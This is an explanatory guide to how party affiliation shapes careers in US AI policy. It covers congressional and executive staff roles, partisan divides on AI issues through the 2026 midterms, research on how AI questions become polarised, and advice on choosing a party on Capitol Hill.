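# Party affiliation and bipartisan framing in US AI policy careers

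## How party shapes AI policy jobs in Washington

AI policy in the United States means deciding what the federal government should fund, buy, test, restrict or leave alone in artificial intelligence. Elected politicians and senior officials make the final decisions, but staff do most of the reading, drafting and negotiating. They include aides to members of Congress, researchers in the agencies that serve Congress, officials in the White House and federal departments, and analysts at think tanks, which produce policy research and proposals from outside government. Party matters to all of these jobs, but in different ways. A senator's aide is publicly tied to the senator's party, while researchers in the agencies that serve Congress answer questions from both parties.

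AI safety is the part of AI policy concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including deliberate misuse (to build a weapon, for instance) and the loss of human control over AI systems. AI policy also covers privacy, discrimination, employment and much else. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a career guide for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, suggests that a reader worried about misuse might work on liability rules that make companies answer for serious harm, while a reader worried about AI takeover might work on requiring safety evaluations before companies deploy powerful systems. Neither policy is inherently partisan, but both put new duties on business, which Republicans and Democrats have argued about for generations, so people who come to the subject for technical reasons soon encounter party politics. Since 2025, many of them have used the term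 "AI security" for much of the same work, with an emphasis on hostile states, theft, cyberattacks and weapons.

For someone choosing a job, the practical differences are who hires, who can dismiss, and how an election affects the position. Many of these jobs are "at will", meaning the employer can end them at any time without giving a reason.

| Job | Who hires | Who can dismiss | After an election |
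|---|---|---|---|
| Personal office staff | The member of Congress | The member, at will | The job usually ends if the member loses or retires |
| Committee staff | The chair for the majority; the senior minority member for the minority | The same people, at will | Posts move between the parties if the chamber changes hands |
| Leadership staff | A party leader in the House or Senate | The leader, at will | The job depends on the leader keeping the position |
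| Staff of Congress's research and audit agencies | The agency | The agency | The job continues |
| Civil servants | A department or agency, on merit | The agency, usually with notice and a right of appeal | The job continues, though some senior policy staff lost protections in June 2026 |
| Political appointees | The president or the president's senior officials | The same people, at will | The job normally ends when the presidency changes hands |
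| Think tank staff | The organisation | The organisation | The job continues, but access to officials may change |
| Placed fellows | A fellowship programme selects; a host office accepts | The programme or the host can end the placement | The placement has a fixed term, and the host may lose office before it ends |

### Congress

A personal office is the staff who work for one member of Congress. Each of the 100 senators and 435 representatives has one and sets its employment policies. Job advertisements in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) listed between three and nine policy areas for each lawyer in these offices, so an aide who handles AI usually handles several unrelated subjects too.

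The Congressional Accountability Act of 1995 bans discrimination by congressional offices, but an exception, quoted in Justia's *Political affiliation and place of residence* (2014), lets them consider an employee's party affiliation, home state and "political compatibility with the employing office". The exception applies to staff of leadership offices and committees and to every member's personal staff, according to the list reproduced by FindLaw. The Senate Employment Office, which helps fill vacancies among roughly 5,000 Senate staff, advises applicants to consider their political preference and their ties to a state, because hiring managers often look for people who exemplify the member's political interests.

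Dismissing staff is equally simple. In the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Model Employee Handbook*, new staff acknowledge that the office can end their employment with or without cause or notice, as long as it does not break discrimination law or House rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2006-2016* notes that a member's retirement or defeat may also cut staff jobs short without warning. A partisan job in Congress is still separate from a campaign job. Under House Ethics Committee guidance, the public salary does not cover campaign duties.

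The two parties hire congressional committee staff separately. Members of the party that controls a chamber chair its committees, and the chairs hire the majority staff. The minority's lead member on each committee, called the ranking member, oversees a smaller staff. Committee aides tend to be more senior than aides in personal offices and to cover fewer subjects, and they do much of the detailed drafting. There are also fewer of them. *Congressional staff*, a Wikipedia article copied on iiab.live, lists 11,692 personal staff and 2,492 committee staff in 2000. The counts are old, but they give a fair idea of the proportions.

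The majority party on a committee chooses the subjects of hearings, decides which bills the committee will amend and vote on (a stage called markup), and can issue subpoenas for testimony or documents. Under the rules in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Affecting Committees* (2005), minority members are entitled to call their own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing on a given matter. Under the same rules, a representative who leaves their party's conference, the formal body of its members in the House, automatically loses any committee seats. Individual members have more power in the Senate, where a single senator can hold up legislation. For impact on AI, 80,000 Hours ranks the majority above the minority, committees above personal offices, and the Senate above the House, all else equal. It bases this judgement on experience and adds that the particular office and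 role can matter a great deal.

Leadership staff work for each party's leaders in the House and Senate, such as the Speaker of the House. They are few (274 in the 2000 count), but they work close to the decisions that determine whether a bill passes. The Speaker, for example, refers each bill to the committees with jurisdiction over it. An AI bill can plausibly belong to several committees, and some will be more likely to support it than others.

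Congress also employs nonpartisan staff. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, writes briefings and legal analysis for members of both parties. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes and investigates how agencies spend money. Both agencies hire their own staff for their expertise, and those staff keep their jobs when the majority changes. Neither agency depends on any one member's favour, but Congress sets their budgets, so they are not entirely free of politics.

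### The executive branch

Political appointees, one of two kinds of employee in the executive branch, are people an administration chooses to advance its priorities. 80,000 Hours counts roughly 4,000 of them, including some 225 in the White House offices, in an executive branch of about three million people. The administration vets them politically, the most senior need Senate confirmation, and they usually leave when the administration changes. Few people start their careers as appointees. Most appointees already have years of experience in Congress, the agencies or think tanks, and connections to the people who choose them.

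Civil servants fill nearly all the other posts. Agencies hire them on merit, and they are supposed to serve any president. In AI policy, they include people who write export controls on advanced chips at the Commerce Department and people who test AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. After a qualifying period, most can expect notice of a dismissal and a chance to appeal it to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board. These protections have traditionally made the civil service the obvious choice for someone who wants to work on AI through several administrations.

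That choice is now less secure for senior officials. The White House order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, which President Trump signed on 3 June 2026, moved a list of policy posts into a new category without the usual protections against dismissal. According to Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms* (2026), the order covered about 8,000 officials, 97% of them at senior level or at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. These officials can no longer appeal to the board. The affected roles include senior advisers, policy analysts and people with a significant part in drafting regulations, and much federal AI policy work is done in roles like these.

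The administration and its critics disagree about how this affects nonpartisanship. The order states that agencies will still fill the posts on merit, and the White House argues that existing procedures make it too hard to remove people for misconduct or poor performance. The government's personnel office says its rule forbids loyalty tests and political discrimination (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). Federal employee unions, which are suing, say the change lets the government fire people for political reasons. The unions have a point, because a ban on political dismissal protects employees less when they cannot appeal to an outside board. However, the 8,000 posts affected are far fewer than the 50,000 the personnel office first estimated, and a junior analyst's position is mostly unchanged, though promotion brings more risk.

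The reclassification of employees as at-will workers may also spread. An administration official told reporters in June that the president could add posts later, and by August the State Department was looking for more jobs to convert, according to Heckman (2026), in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*. In July 2025, Trump also created another way to hire political staff, a category called Schedule G for those who make or advocate policy. Newhouse (2026), in *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification*, reported that the administration was already using it.

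### Think tanks and fellowships

Think tanks hire and dismiss staff as private employers do, so an election does not directly remove anyone, but it changes which officials will talk to them. Some think tanks are close to a party and others avoid any tie. New administrations often recruit from those that share their outlook, and junior researchers sometimes follow a boss into government. A researcher at a think tank close to the losing party may keep the same job and salary for four years but have far less influence on the White House.

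Fellowships offer a way around slow federal hiring and the need for connections. Programmes such as TechCongress and Horizon select people with technical or policy expertise, fund them, and place them temporarily with a host, often a congressional office. A programme may work with both parties, but each fellow spends the placement in one office. If that office belongs to a member of Congress, later employers can take it as a sign of the fellow's party affiliation.

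Even small signals, such as party registration, campaign donations and membership of a partisan student group, can help a candidate get jobs with one party and hurt their chances with the other, according to 80,000 Hours. This is especially true of jobs with political vetting. Some people therefore become associated with a party before they have thought about whether they want to be.

### Nonpartisan and bipartisan

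"Nonpartisan" and "bipartisan" describe different ways of working. Nonpartisan work takes no party's side. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) sets out the legal arguments about the new civil service category and lists options for Congress without recommending any, including writing President Biden's earlier protections into law, writing the Trump administration's rule into law, and leaving the matter alone.

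Bipartisan work has the support of both parties, but the people who do it may be as partisan as anyone else. In February 2024 the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic minority leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a task force on AI with 12 members from each party. The Washington Examiner's *Feds' approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration* (2024) names its leaders as Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. A nonpartisan employer wants staff who keep their politics out of the work, whereas a bipartisan project may need both Republicans and Democrats whom their own parties trust.

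### From 2023 to the 2026 election

The task force worked at a time when neither party had a settled position on AI. For two years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the response in Washington did not follow party lines, and concern about China was the main common ground. Donald Trump's own supporters were divided. Elon Musk had signed a 2023 petition to pause the training of powerful AI systems, while the investor Marc Andreessen wanted government to stay out. President Biden's broad executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, gave the parties something to disagree about. Trump promised to cancel it at a rally in Iowa late that year. In July 2024 the Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform, pledging to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".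 Republicans would instead support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The party did not specify which ideas it meant by "Radical Leftwing". By then, Defense One (2024) reported, the order had led to guardrails on federal agencies' own use of AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a rule against discrimination by AI systems in health programmes. The two-sentence platform passage did not mention catastrophic risk.

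Trump won the November 2024 election and revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Federal policy then turned toward deregulation. That year he rolled back Biden's broad controls on chip exports, Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws, and in December he signed an order intended to weaken such laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. In November 2026, Democrats won the House and the Senate. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expected the new committee chairs to use subpoenas and hearings to examine technology companies more closely. The chairs take over in January 2027, while Trump remains president and continues to choose appointees. Congress and the executive branch will therefore offer AI policy staff openly political jobs on opposite sides for the following two years.

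Anyone who wants to work on AI policy has to learn where the parties actually disagree on AI, then decide whether to align with a party on Capitol Hill, and which one. Outside government, they can choose among left-wing, right-wing and centrist think tanks, but they also have to consider who funds the work. Because passing a bill usually takes votes from both parties, people also consider whether to present a concern about AI as a matter of national security or competition with China, and whether doing so helps. Some also have to decide whether to support candidates for office, and from which party.

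## Finding where the parties divide on AI

Before choosing a party or an employer, someone who wants to change AI policy needs to know how partisan their issue already is. This varies widely across AI issues. The House voted 409 to 2 to pass the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Members are much more divided over whether companies that develop AI should have new legal duties.

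### What members of Congress have said

In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, sorted 256 representatives and senators into "positive", "critical" and "mixed" on AI. (The party breakdown, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, adds up to 255.) She rated nearly 70% of the Republicans positive and under 15% critical, and nearly 60% of the Democrats critical and under 15% positive. At the end of 2024, all 24 members of the House task force on AI had signed on to 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that much of that cooperation had since "ground to a halt", and partly blamed Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term.

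Mathur labelled members based on their public statements and bills. Mathur usually chose "critical" for members who had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or spoken sceptically about AI, and "positive" for those who had argued for deregulation to speed AI up. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, for example, had written an article in favour of easier permits for AI infrastructure. Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their label. Ten gave interviews, 38 more sent statements, and Mathur changed some labels in response.

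Almost all the requests for a change came from Democrats. Communications staff called, emailed and texted to say that "critical" was too simple for their member. Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that without better preparation for AI, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After Mathur's email, he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" but also mentioned its risks, and Mathur moved him to "mixed". About a dozen Democrats left the "critical" group this way. The only Republican office to ask for a change wanted to make clear that its member was very positive.

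A dozen out of 134 is nine percentage points, so before the emails the share of critical Democrats was close to 70%, about as lopsided as the Republican figure. The apparent difference in unity between the parties thus depends partly on which offices wrote back. The requests still show that many Democrats do not want to look anti-AI, even while they sponsor bills to restrain it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told NOTUS that the industry's campaign money affects members. Some Democrats also worry about falling behind China.

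Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective", and it has two other weaknesses for someone planning a bill. It leaves out more than half of Congress, presumably the members who have said least about AI, some of whom may be the easiest to persuade. The labels also combine very different positions. "Critical" covers both a Democrat who wants to keep state AI laws in force and Bernie Sanders, who wants to stop the construction of data centres. None of the Republican members Mathur talked to said there should be no regulation at all. The database gives a reasonable first guess about a member's general direction, but the member's own bills and statements are a better guide to their view of a particular proposal. It will also need an update in January 2027, when the Democrats who won more than 40 House seats from Republicans take office.

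### Factions inside each party

Two months after the NOTUS count, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) advised readers not to expect clean Republican and Democratic platforms on AI. Both accounts can be right, because members' general attitudes follow party lines fairly closely while each party is divided over specific questions such as data centres, children's safety and surveillance.

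In *The AI factions* (2026), Kate Gage, executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, tries to map those disputes and describes six groups. The institute updated the guide three days after the midterm elections.

| Faction | Outlook |
|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI will bring abundance; regulation protects established companies and helps China; one federal law should replace state laws |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic; the leading developers need binding rules now, and both parties must own the issue |
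| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination are the main dangers |
| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI; Democrats should be the party that confronts the industry |
| MAGA Populists | Trump supporters who distrust big technology companies, especially over child safety and data centres |
| Pragmatists | They work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns |

These categories are one observer's, and many people fit more than one. They are most useful as a guide to vocabulary. In the September version of the guide, Gage noted that "safety" means preventing human extinction to the AI Safety faction, preventing discrimination to AI Ethics, and protecting children to MAGA populists. People on the Tech Right often take it as cover for regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. A researcher who asks a Republican aide for a meeting about "AI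 safety" could easily end up discussing chatbots and teenagers. Naming the harm and the proposed rule in the first sentence of the request avoids the confusion.

Among Republicans, the main division is between the Tech Right and the populists. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes conservatives who fear that AI will displace workers, harm children and concentrate power in a small elite. It counts Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri among them and acknowledges that their proposals are sometimes vague, particularly on jobs. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reports that in March, Republicans in Congress were also split on specific policies, including whether to make platforms liable for harm to children or settle for transparency and parental controls, and how to protect artists and writers whose work companies use to train AI.

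The populists have less access to the administration than their numbers might suggest, which matters to anyone hoping to reach the White House through the populist right. Amy Kremer, a longtime Tea Party figure, chairs Humans First, a group that campaigns for an "America First AI policy", and the group's spokesman was a Trump surrogate in 2016. But a source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House, and some conservative outlets accuse the group of being a front for the left.

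Democrats disagree most openly about data centres. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building them, and Senator Mark Warner of Virginia criticised the proposal. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, had earlier called for three years and is pressing for a longer pause than Hochul's. Labour unions are divided too. According to Gage, construction unions want the jobs and resist a moratorium, while a national teachers' union helps fund a group that campaigns against the industry's candidates.

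Some alliances cross party lines. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian Republicans to close loopholes that let data brokers collect Americans' personal information. Sanders and Hawley both opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that "populism versus institutionalism" describes the politics of AI better than a debate about human dignity or authenticity does. It adds that Trump has complicated this division by siding with technology companies against consumer protections that populists might be expected to want. When studying a particular member, it helps to know whether they distrust large companies as well as which party they belong to.

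### What voters think

Voters are much less divided by party than members are, at least on data centres. Gage cites an Annenberg poll of 1,320 people from June and July 2026, in which 61% opposed a data centre near their home and 14% supported one. Gage also reports that three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans oppose a nearby data centre. In November, voters in ten states went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

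This puts many Republican voters at odds with a congressional party that is nearly 70% positive about AI, although the two figures measure different things. People can like AI and still object to a data centre that raises their electricity bill. The NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, is also hard to interpret because it combined the two subjects in one question.

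Small changes in wording can matter as much as party. In *AIPolitics 18*, Saunders discusses November 2025 polling by David Shor, a Democratic analyst. The seven largest technology companies had an average net favourability (the share of people who liked them minus the share who disliked them) of +34, while "Big Tech" scored −2. Saunders took the figures from a report that a centre-left coalition backed by the technology industry published to warn Democrats against attacking technology companies, so the choice of poll was not neutral. Even so, the 36-point gap is a good reason to check the exact question before showing a poll to a congressional office.

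Republican members also have reasons to stay closer to the president than to their voters on AI. Vince Fong, a California Republican, told NOTUS that Trump is the strongest voice on why America must lead in AI. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, quoted in Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on David Sacks, the investor who advised him on it. He said Sacks's interests were those of Big Tech and conflicted with those of Trump's base. If the White House opposes a bill, a poll showing that Republican voters want limits on AI may therefore do little to change a Republican member's vote.

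### Why some AI questions turn partisan

Counts and polls describe the current division but do not explain how it arises. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), the political scientists Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff looked for an explanation in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI was new enough that neither party had a fixed position. They surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and examined the hearings, testimony and votes behind AI regulation in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four "partisan triggers": how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders take part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of.

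Idaho shows why it matters how a bill's supporters define the problem. In 2019 its legislature considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first presented the bill as protection against racial bias. One legislator denied that the tools had this bias, and a lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys called it "a theoretical potential problem". The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then emphasised that nobody outside the companies could see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept a requirement to open them to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously. The survey fits this account. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but the parties divided over 2021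 bills in Illinois and Colorado that centred on racial bias.

In Illinois, whether the parties agreed depended on the policy tool. In 2019, legislators from both parties backed a law that required employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required companies that relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions and a Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". In the survey, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support expanding the government's AI capacity and expertise.

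Two AI bills in Colorado drew different stakeholders and different party votes. A 2021 bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A 2022 bill to pause purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools won some Republican votes, although it was the stricter kind of regulation. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the developer Clearview AI. Police and other users of the technology were divided.

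Industry sometimes supports regulation. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds, helped draft Idaho's bill because the software threatened its members' business. Republican legislators in the survey ranked companies far higher as a source of advice than Democrats did, so an established industry threatened by AI can win Republican support for a new rule.

The policy area is the broadest of the triggers. Political scientists use "policy subsystem" for the officials, interest groups and habitual arguments around an established subject such as policing or insurance. An AI bill on such a subject tends to get drawn into existing disputes. Jacobson and colleagues found that 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans said the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, the figures were 53%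 and 48%.

Because AI touches so many subjects, advocates have some choice about which policy area to pursue a proposal in. Jacobson and colleagues call choosing the area with the most favorable politics "subsystem shopping." Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept the debate from being only about crime. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over algorithms in the state's Medicaid decisions. This interested legislators who had opposed the Idaho bill, because it broadened the subject to the government's use of technology in general.

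Agreement of this kind can be shallow. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, argued that notifying applicants might do nothing about discrimination while helping employers justify using AI. Republicans may accept a light rule to avoid a stronger one while Democrats accept it as a first step toward one, in which case the dispute returns with the next bill.

The evidence is thin in places. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators and heard back from under 2% of them, and those who replied probably care more about AI than their colleagues do. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so even in a random sample, a gap between the parties would have to reach roughly 18 points to stand out from chance. The gap on police use is well above that threshold, but the survey could have missed a real ten-point difference on questions where it detected none, such as whether to require companies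 to carry out risk assessments for certain products. All the laws in the case studies passed, so they offer no evidence about why bills fail. The data also come from state legislatures before ChatGPT, when AI developers barely lobbied there. The triggers are best treated as informed questions to ask about a bill in Congress, and they cannot predict its vote count.

### How far the White House moved in 2026

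The president's position can change the answers to those questions within weeks, as it did in 2026. After a year of deregulation, the administration became interested in testing frontier models, the most capable AI systems available. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine new models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and misuse (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

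The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to be covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that developers may then give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days, but do not have to. The order does not require licensing or approval.

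Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presented the order as a reversal. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order laid out the basis for a workable system of regulation but failed to make it mandatory. The administration's position has shifted since January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order, but its view of the problem has changed much more than its view of regulation. It now accepts that officials should look for dangerous capabilities before release, but still leaves the decision to the companies.

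In early August the administration announced that it had finished the framework, but did not publish it or say when companies would start using it. Five Democratic senators, including Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to ask for details and complained of an "unpredictable approach" (Fortune, 2026). They objected to secrecy and inconsistency, whereas the older argument was about whether government should look at the models at all.

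The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which commits them to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), it also vaguely mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord is also voluntary, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

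That day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. People writing to the administration may now see the phrase applied to ordinary software, although AI researchers would use it only for systems far more capable than humans.

These changes make older evidence about Republicans less reliable. A senator who dismissed model testing in 2025 was in line with the White House then but may not be now. Even members who follow the subject needed time to adjust. When Semafor asked Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, about AI legislation the day after Trump signed the June order, he asked for "a few days back here to put everything together again".

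### Checking a proposal against the triggers

The four triggers can serve as a checklist for a draft bill.

| Trigger | Question to ask | Both parties are more likely to agree on | The parties are more likely to split over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | What harm does the bill address? | A new technical problem, privacy, secrecy | Racial bias, or another issue one party already owns |
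| Policy tool | What would anyone have to do? | Notice, consent, public access to information | Binding rules, reporting duties, larger agencies |
| Stakeholders | Who will testify on each side? | A bill with academic support, or support from an industry that AI threatens | A bill that sets business groups against civil rights groups |
| Policy area | Which older argument will the bill join? | Government's own use of technology | Insurance regulation, policing |

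Suppose the bill would require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. On the problem definition, it does well if the tests cover a model's ability to assist with cyberattacks or weapons, because the Trump administration already shares much of that concern. A version that also tested for discrimination would probably lose Republican support, judging by Illinois and Colorado. Loss of human control over AI is harder to assess. It helps that neither party is closely identified with the issue, but some on the Tech Right would suspect the large developers of promoting it to burden their rivals.

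Most of the disagreement is over whether safety measures should be mandatory. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would introduce tests before release but leave reporting of safety incidents voluntary, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Ted Cruz, the Republican who has chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objects even to much weaker measures. In IAPP's account of one of his hearings, he regarded even testing regimes as unnecessary at best and called guidance documents "something out of Orwell". Democrats will control the committee's agenda from January 2027, so Cruz will no longer be able to keep such a bill off it. The bill would still need some Republican support in the Senate, and either the signature of a president who has twice chosen a voluntary system or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

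Several developers already give the government early access to their models, so it is harder for them to argue that testing is impossible. However, they may prefer to keep that access voluntary, and they are far better organised than Clearview AI was in Colorado. The sponsors would want testimony from independent researchers who have tested models themselves. They could also seek witnesses from an established industry with something to lose, as the bail companies had in Idaho. Banks are plausible candidates because AI-assisted hackers threaten them directly.

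Cybersecurity is probably the most favourable policy area, and the June order has already put testing there by assigning it to the Treasury and the security agencies. Consumer protection would revive the argument between business and regulators that divided Colorado in 2021. A bipartisan House group on AI may soon be another option. IAPP reported that House Democrats have discussed setting one up once they take the majority, although the talks were at an early stage.

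Many Republicans could therefore accept the bill's purpose, but most would probably resist its main requirement. Making the tests voluntary would remove much of that resistance, but it would add little to the June order and would let companies refuse. As a compromise, the sponsors could require developers to publish the results of tests they already run. That is closer to the disclosure rules that passed easily in Idaho and Illinois, but it could still face partisan opposition, since some Illinois Republicans voted against a reporting duty that carried no penalty.

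## Choosing a party on Capitol Hill

Congressional staff draft and negotiate bills on AI testing, and nearly all of them work for one party or the other. House rules let a committee hire nonpartisan staff if a majority of each party's members on the committee agrees, according to the Congressional Research Service, but people can't count on finding such a post. Most have to choose a party before they apply, often for a first job that has little to do with AI.

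### The one-switch rule

People in Washington generally assume that congressional staff share their boss's party, whatever the staff privately believe. In 2014 a reader asked Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, whether to refuse an internship with the wrong party if it was the only offer. The reply, *How and When to Switch Political Parties*, described Washington as a place where you "pick your party and stay with it". The columnist added that staff could switch once but not switch back.

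The way offices hire helps to explain this. Many openings never reach a public job board, and hiring managers tend to interview people recommended by someone they know. After two years in a Democratic office, an aide's contacts and referees are mostly Democrats, who can do little to help the aide get a job with a Republican. Trust matters too, because staff hear about vote counts and negotiating positions that their boss wants to keep from the other side.

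80,000 Hours currently gives similar but less exact advice. It tells readers that people in Congress almost always pick a party and stick with it, but doesn't mention a limit of one switch. Both pieces of advice rest on experience rather than a count of staff who have switched parties. Such a count would be possible because both chambers publish their payrolls. *Expertise Acquisition in Congress* (Fong, Lowande and Rauh, 2023) used those records to follow staff between offices from 2011 to 2022, but it studied turnover and training, not changes of party.

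In July 2023, Axios profiled nine people working on AI for Republicans and mentioned no earlier job with a Democrat for any of them. Senator Mike Rounds's national security adviser had previously worked for another Republican senator. Others came from the State Department, the law and lobbying firm Akin Gump, and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The profiles were only a line or two long and could easily have left out a junior job. Still, these offices seem to have found it easier to hire from outside Congress than from the other party.

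The one-switch limit is best treated as a warning about reputation. An applicant can explain one change of party by pointing to a home-state internship or a sincere change of mind, but a second change looks like opportunism. Members can still hire someone who has switched more than once, although few have a reason to.

### What employers can see

An employer who doubts an applicant's loyalties has several places to look, and the applicant can clean up only some of them.

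| Evidence | Where an employer finds it | Can the applicant undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in congressional offices | CV; published House and Senate pay records | No, though a later job may outweigh it |
| Campaign work | CV; former colleagues; campaigns' spending reports | No |
| Donations to federal candidates | Federal Election Commission database | No; a gift to the other party only adds a second record |
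| Party registration | Voter files, in states that register voters by party | Yes, for the future, but older copies of the file survive |
| Social media posts | A search | Partly; other people may have kept copies |
| Student political groups | CV; old web pages | Mostly |
| Referees | Phone calls | Partly; the applicant picks the referees, but employers also call people they know |

Political donations are often public, which catches out people who assume they are private. Federal campaigns must report the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives more than $200 in an election cycle, and the Federal Election Commission puts the reports online, where anyone can search them by name. ActBlue and WinRed, the main online donation platforms for Democrats and Republicans, report individual contributions of any size, so a $10 donation made at university may still be searchable ten years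 later.

No published scale shows how much each of these counts. A job with a member of the other party is surely the strongest evidence, because it took months of work and former colleagues remember it. Registration is weak evidence, because many people register with whichever party has the competitive local primary. Anyone who has not yet chosen a party can avoid most of the trouble by not donating until they do. Someone with an old donation to the other side should look up the record before an interview and be ready to explain it.

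### Who can cross more easily

The usual exception to the rule is an internship with a member from the applicant's home state. Roll Call advised readers that such an internship could still lead to a job with the other party, because many members work closely with their whole state delegation. It also suggested trying the House, since most states have more representatives than senators and one may belong to the applicant's preferred party. An internship with that representative is the better option where it exists, because an intern's first contacts and references come from the host office and are more useful if they are in the party where the intern hopes to stay.

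A second column, Roll Call's *How and When to Switch Political Parties, Part 2*, added exceptions for people with jobs. A new member may keep a predecessor's staff, particularly those who help constituents with their problems. An aide may be able to apply to both parties if they know one recurring bill well, such as the renewal of federal transport programmes, or work on a subject that divides regions more than parties, as some farm policy does.

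The specialist exception applies to some AI work. An expert on chip exports or on testing models for cyberattack skills works on subjects that concern both parties, and few applicants can do that work. A lawyer who has spent three years drafting liability rules for a Democrat would find it much harder to move to a Republican office, because the parties disagree about what those rules should be. Committees leave some room for bipartisan work, but the columnist saw their staff as largely an extension of the parties.

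### Making the choice

Political conviction should come first in choosing a party, since AI may take up only a small part of an aide's week. A practical test is for applicants to read a member's last twenty press releases and ask which ones they could have written without embarrassment. Nobody agrees with all of them, but an applicant who could not have written most of them should look elsewhere, however good the member is on AI.

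If both parties pass that test, the next consideration is the applicant's home state. Offices like applicants with local ties, and a first job is hard to get without some advantage. Applicants whose state elects members of both parties can use their ties with either one. If the state elects only one party, they can work for that party or give up the advantage and compete for jobs in other states' offices against applicants with ties there. For a permanent job, giving up the advantage is usually better than joining the wrong party, because local ties matter most at the start of a career and the party label lasts.

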